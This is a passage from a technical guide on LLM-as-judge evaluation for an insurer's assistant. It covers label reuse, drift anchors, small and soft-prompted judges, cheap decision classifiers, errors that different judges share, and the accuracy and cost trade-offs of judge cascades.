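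In Li's full system, a cheap judge grades everything and a strong one grades about 30% of items plus the anchors. This costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade everything. The system also tracks each topic separately, because a version that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them. The insurer can track topics separately by tagging replies with their topic, without building a judge for each topic.

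### Which labels the team can reuse

Expert labels describe a reply and a criterion, so they stay valid when the judge changes:

| What changes | What happens to the expert labels |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, settings or prompt wording | Reuse them, and measure the judge's error rates and offset again |
| The number of judges | Reuse them, if the items have topic and intent tags |
| A criterion or a company rule | Relabel the affected replies on the affected dimensions |
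| The assistant | Keep them, but also label a sample of its new replies |
| What customers ask about | Keep them for the old topics, and label replies on the new ones |

Anchors last longer than test items because they are only needed to check whether a judge's scoring has changed. The team can't reuse test items once it has tuned or chosen a judge on them.

Suppose the insurer stops requiring approval for knee MRIs in January, and 15 of its 200 medical test replies concern such scans. An expert has to reconsider completeness on all 15, which takes an hour and a half at six minutes each. Accuracy labels may change too, because a reply that says approval is necessary is now wrong. Unless someone also updates the anchors, Li's monitor may report drift when the judge is correctly applying the new rule.

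A new version of the assistant usually means more work, because it may make mistakes that last year's replies don't contain.

### Small models and shared models with add-ons

Some teams reduce running costs by hosting a small model on their own computers, which also lets them decide when it changes. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes a telecoms system that turns questions into database queries. Its judge, GPT-4o mini, had a kappa of 0.04 with human graders. Prompt changes raised this to at most 0.37, while Qwen3.6-27B, which the team hosted itself, reached 0.72. Each Qwen call cost about 1/300 as much as a call to Claude Opus 4.7. The direct comparison of the two models used only 96 items, too few to settle which was more accurate, so the team chose on cost. The study recommends regularly checking any production judge against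 human labels from its own field.

A team can also distil a judge by training a small model on a larger one's verdicts. The small model is cheaper to run, but it can learn the larger one's mistakes. Like any fine-tuned judge, it may need retraining as the assistant improves.

Another option is to keep one open model and train a small add-on for each kind of grading. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) uses soft prompts to fit a judge to the way people label. A soft prompt is a short series of learned vectors that the model receives with its input, while the model's weights stay fixed. If each soft prompt had 100 vectors of 5,120 numbers, all 240 prompts together would contain about 123 million numbers, less than half a per cent of the parameters in a 27-billion-parameter model.

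Storage is therefore a minor concern, but every add-on still needs labels for training and testing. Add-ons generally depend on the model they were trained with, so upgrading that model could mean retraining all 240. The insurer could reuse the labels, but it would have to validate every judge again.

### Cheap classifiers and shared errors

Decision models, which return probabilities without writing an explanation, are cheaper still. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, an open model fine-tuned from Qwen3.8-27B. Both grade every criterion in one request and cost about one cent per 1,000 verdicts. The ordinary LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long.

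The decision models were often as accurate as the LLM judges. When the LLM judges scored one criterion per call, Jev was significantly better in four of 27 comparisons, significantly worse in four and at parity in eight. The other 11 were inconclusive. The Decider was better in eight comparisons and worse in five. Three of its wins were on assistant replies from HelpSteer2, a dataset whose labels the Decider was trained on, so it may do less well on an insurer's replies.

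Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges repeated most of the decision models' most confident errors, even though the two kinds of judge work very differently. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven panels and checked how three LLM judges had graded the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) matched Jev's wrong answer. They estimated that independent errors would have produced a 50% match, based on how often each LLM judge gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. The vendors' more expensive models repeated 95% of the errors. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 87%, against an expected 48%.

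Some of these errors may be defensible verdicts, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on panels with several human raters were on items where the raters disagreed. Disagreement can't explain the repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

### What a cascade can gain

In a cascade, a cheap judge grades everything and passes its least confident verdicts to a more expensive judge, the fallback. *Who judges the judges?* credits Jung and colleagues (2025) with a version of this design for LLM judges. The cascade can be more accurate than its fallback only if the cheap judge does better on the items it keeps:

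cascade's accuracy − fallback's accuracy = k × (a₁ − a₂)

Here k is the share of items the cheap judge keeps, and a₁ and a₂ are the cheap judge's and the fallback's accuracy on those items. On HelpSteer2, Jev kept 85.5% of verdicts and was 7.6 points more accurate on them than the fallback, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the cascade was 6.5 points more accurate than the fallback alone. The cascade was still 1.4 points less accurate than Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, because DeepSeek V4 Pro judged these replies poorly.

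Cascades that started with Jev and used the cheaper LLM judges as fallbacks beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Even this figure is biased upward, because Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold on the items they used to measure the gain. With more expensive fallbacks, one cascade beat the best judge in their group by 3.7 points, but none gained more than 1.7 points when the cheaper judges were included in the comparison. Cascades that started with the Decider gained at most 1.8 points in any of these tests, largely because the Decider was already the best single judge on most panels.

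Cascades are better at saving money. On seven of the nine panels, a cascade starting with Jev matched the best LLM judge for less than half the cost. When the LLM judges graded the whole rubric at once, it did so on four. For the insurer, halving Gemini's monthly bill of $247 would save enough to pay for about two hours of grading at $60 an hour.

Setting up the cascade could easily take longer than that, because the team has to check the cheap judge's confidence separately for each criterion. Jev's confidence did not predict whether it was right on learners' essays, and on the factuality of long answers it tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

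A new judge may repeat the errors of the judges the insurer already has. The LLM judges repeated Jev's errors most often on its confident verdicts, which are the ones a cascade keeps. In the telecoms study, three strong judges agreed on about 90% of items, and their kappa with human graders on those items was 0.79. The insurer should therefore spend part of its labelling budget on a random sample of replies that its judges confidently passed, because experts may find faults that every judge missed.
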